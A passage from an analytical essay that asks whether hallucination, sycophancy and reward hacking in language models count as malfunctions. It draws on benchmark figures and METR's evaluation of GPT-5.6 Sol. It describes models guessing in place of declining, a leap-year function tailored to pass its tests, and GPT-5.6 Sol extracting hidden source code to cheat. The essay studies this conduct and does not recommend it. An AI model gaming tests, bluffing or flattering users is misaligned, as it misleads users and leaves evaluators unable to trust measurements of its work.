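In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers to SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The figures for wrong answers come from subtracting one published score from another.

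| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the other. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

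If developers choose between versions of a model by their accuracy, they select *for* guessing. Guessing also produces false answers, but these don't help a version get chosen, because a false answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know". So there is selection *of* false answers but not *for* them, as there was selection of heavy coats in polar bears. With sycophancy, by contrast, agreeing with a false claim may itself earn the reward. The contrast is not perfect, since some benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that such a grader may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

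On the selected-effect account, the function of a disposition to guess is presumably to get answers right. A made-up birthday is a failed guess, but the disposition that produced it may still be working normally, just as a bird's mating display may be working normally when it attracts no mate. A model that bluffs whenever it is unsure could be doing what selection favoured.

This is an argument from incentives, and neither paper traces how a particular model learned to guess during training. OpenAI's post says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The 2026 article says that developers select models using such scores, yet it calls hallucination an "unintended outcome". These claims are compatible because developers can select for a behaviour without meaning to.

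One result makes the models look worse than students who exploit a test's scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues also ran the test with the scoring rule written into each question. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty for a mistake was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. If adjusting to a stated penalty is one of their functions, they perform it badly. A defender could reply that it isn't one of their functions, because their training may rarely have rewarded them for paying attention to a penalty.

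These models date from 2025, and there is less evidence about newer ones. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on a test called AA-Omniscience. This was the highest score so far, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly 90%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the second must be a share of only the questions that the model failed to get right. It would then have given wrong answers to a little under 39% of all the questions. If this second-hand report is accurate, the highest-scoring model on the test gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on most of the questions it failed to get right.

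Developers' intentions are much clearer. According to OpenAI's post, the company's Model Spec states that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. The invented birthday is therefore a failure on the simple designer view, however well guessing scores on benchmarks. A company that refused the consistency check only to protect its accuracy score would be tolerating hallucination, though the check also has the drawback of requiring the model to run three times for each question.

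### Reward hacking

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and supplies tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The agent writes code that returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year. All three tests pass, but the code returns the wrong answer for 2028.

How often models reward hack depends heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *SpecBench* (2026) reports rates of roughly 70 to 84% on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics chips, and 44% on a set of optimisation problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on Kernel-Bench, despite its 0% rate on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

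How often a model hacks is also a poor guide to how bad the hacking is. In *SpecBench*, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often on Kernel-Bench, but the average gap between its measured and real performance was the largest. The gap also widened as agents had more steps.

Reward hacking fits the selected-effect account better than hallucination does. Developers often train coding models by running tests on the code the models write and rewarding them when the tests pass. An invented birthday earns no reward, but the leap-year trick would earn as much as an honest solution, and would do so *because* the code was tailored to the tests. If such tricks came up in training and passed the tests, training selected for them.

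Outsiders usually cannot know whether they did. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on example conversations, and it came top of the first benchmark, as one would expect if rewards encourage hacking. But it is only one model and may differ from the others in many ways.

The programmer wanted a function that works for every year, so on the designer's or the user's view the trick is a failure. Houkes and Vermaas would probably say that it ruins the use plan, which is to run the tests and rely on the code if it passes. But whether something is a hack depends on what the task-setter wanted, which can be harder to establish than a fact such as someone's birthday. If the programmer had said only "make these tests pass", the agent would have done as he asked. In a competition to make code run faster, judges may disagree about whether a shortcut is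 ingenious or a cheat.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

The question of what a task is for can also affect measurements of a model's abilities. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

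METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its estimate depended heavily on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
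|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimates range from about one long working day, which would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, to nearly seven working weeks.

In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if we leave out the tasks where it cheated. So its time horizon could be shorter than these tasks, longer than them or exactly as long, depending on how we count cheating, even though its behaviour is the same.

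Cheating is a way to succeed at a task if the goal is only to pass it, but not if the task is meant to show whether the model can write software. METR usually takes the second view and counts cheating as failure, which seems right. But this may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been available.

METR warns that none of the three figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The longest lies well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating attempts left no data at all for several informative long tasks. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. So the figures show how much the scoring rule matters for this model, but they don't tell us how capable it is. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication,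 though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

### The three failings compared

| | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common is it? | Nearly every model, usually in a minority of replies | All four models in the SimpleQA experiment, in 28 to 47% of answers | Many models, at rates from 0 to 84% depending on the task |
| What does training favour? | Agreement, where raters prefer it | Guessing, though false answers earn nothing | Passing the tests, by whatever route |
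| Do developers intend it? | Generally not, except perhaps in companion apps | No | No |

On the statistical account, these behaviours are not malfunctions at their ordinary levels, but an unusually bad case can be. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment have an average error rate of about 37%, and two standard deviations above that is in the mid-fifties. By that standard, o4-mini was malfunctioning when it got 75% wrong. However, it is an older and smaller model, so the four models may be the wrong reference class for it. For reward hacking, we have to choose the tasks as well as the models, because Claude Opus 4.5 would count as normal on one benchmark and as the worst of three models on another.

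On the selected-effect account, reward hacking is the strongest candidate for a function, at least in a model whose training rewarded successful hacks. Agreeing with users is a plausible candidate where raters preferred it. Stating falsehoods is the weakest candidate, because the usual scoring rewards guesses for being right.

The verdict on all three failings is almost the same under accounts based on design or use. An assistant sold and bought for facts and working code fails when it flatters users, makes things up or games the tests. The exceptions depend on the product. A novelist may want invented birthdays, and a company may ask an agent to look for ways around its tests to find out whether they are any good.

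All these theories could count a model as malfunctioning if it bluffs far more than its rivals, was trained with penalties for wrong answers, and is sold as reliable. They disagree about ordinary models. Suppose every developer started training new models with Kalai and colleagues' penalties. On the selected-effect account, a new model that still bluffed when it was unlikely to be right might be malfunctioning as soon as its training ended. On the statistical account, it would be normal until most other models had improved. For OpenAI's models, the verdict based on the designer's intentions would stay the same, because the company already says that it prefers an honest "I don't know" to a confident mistake.
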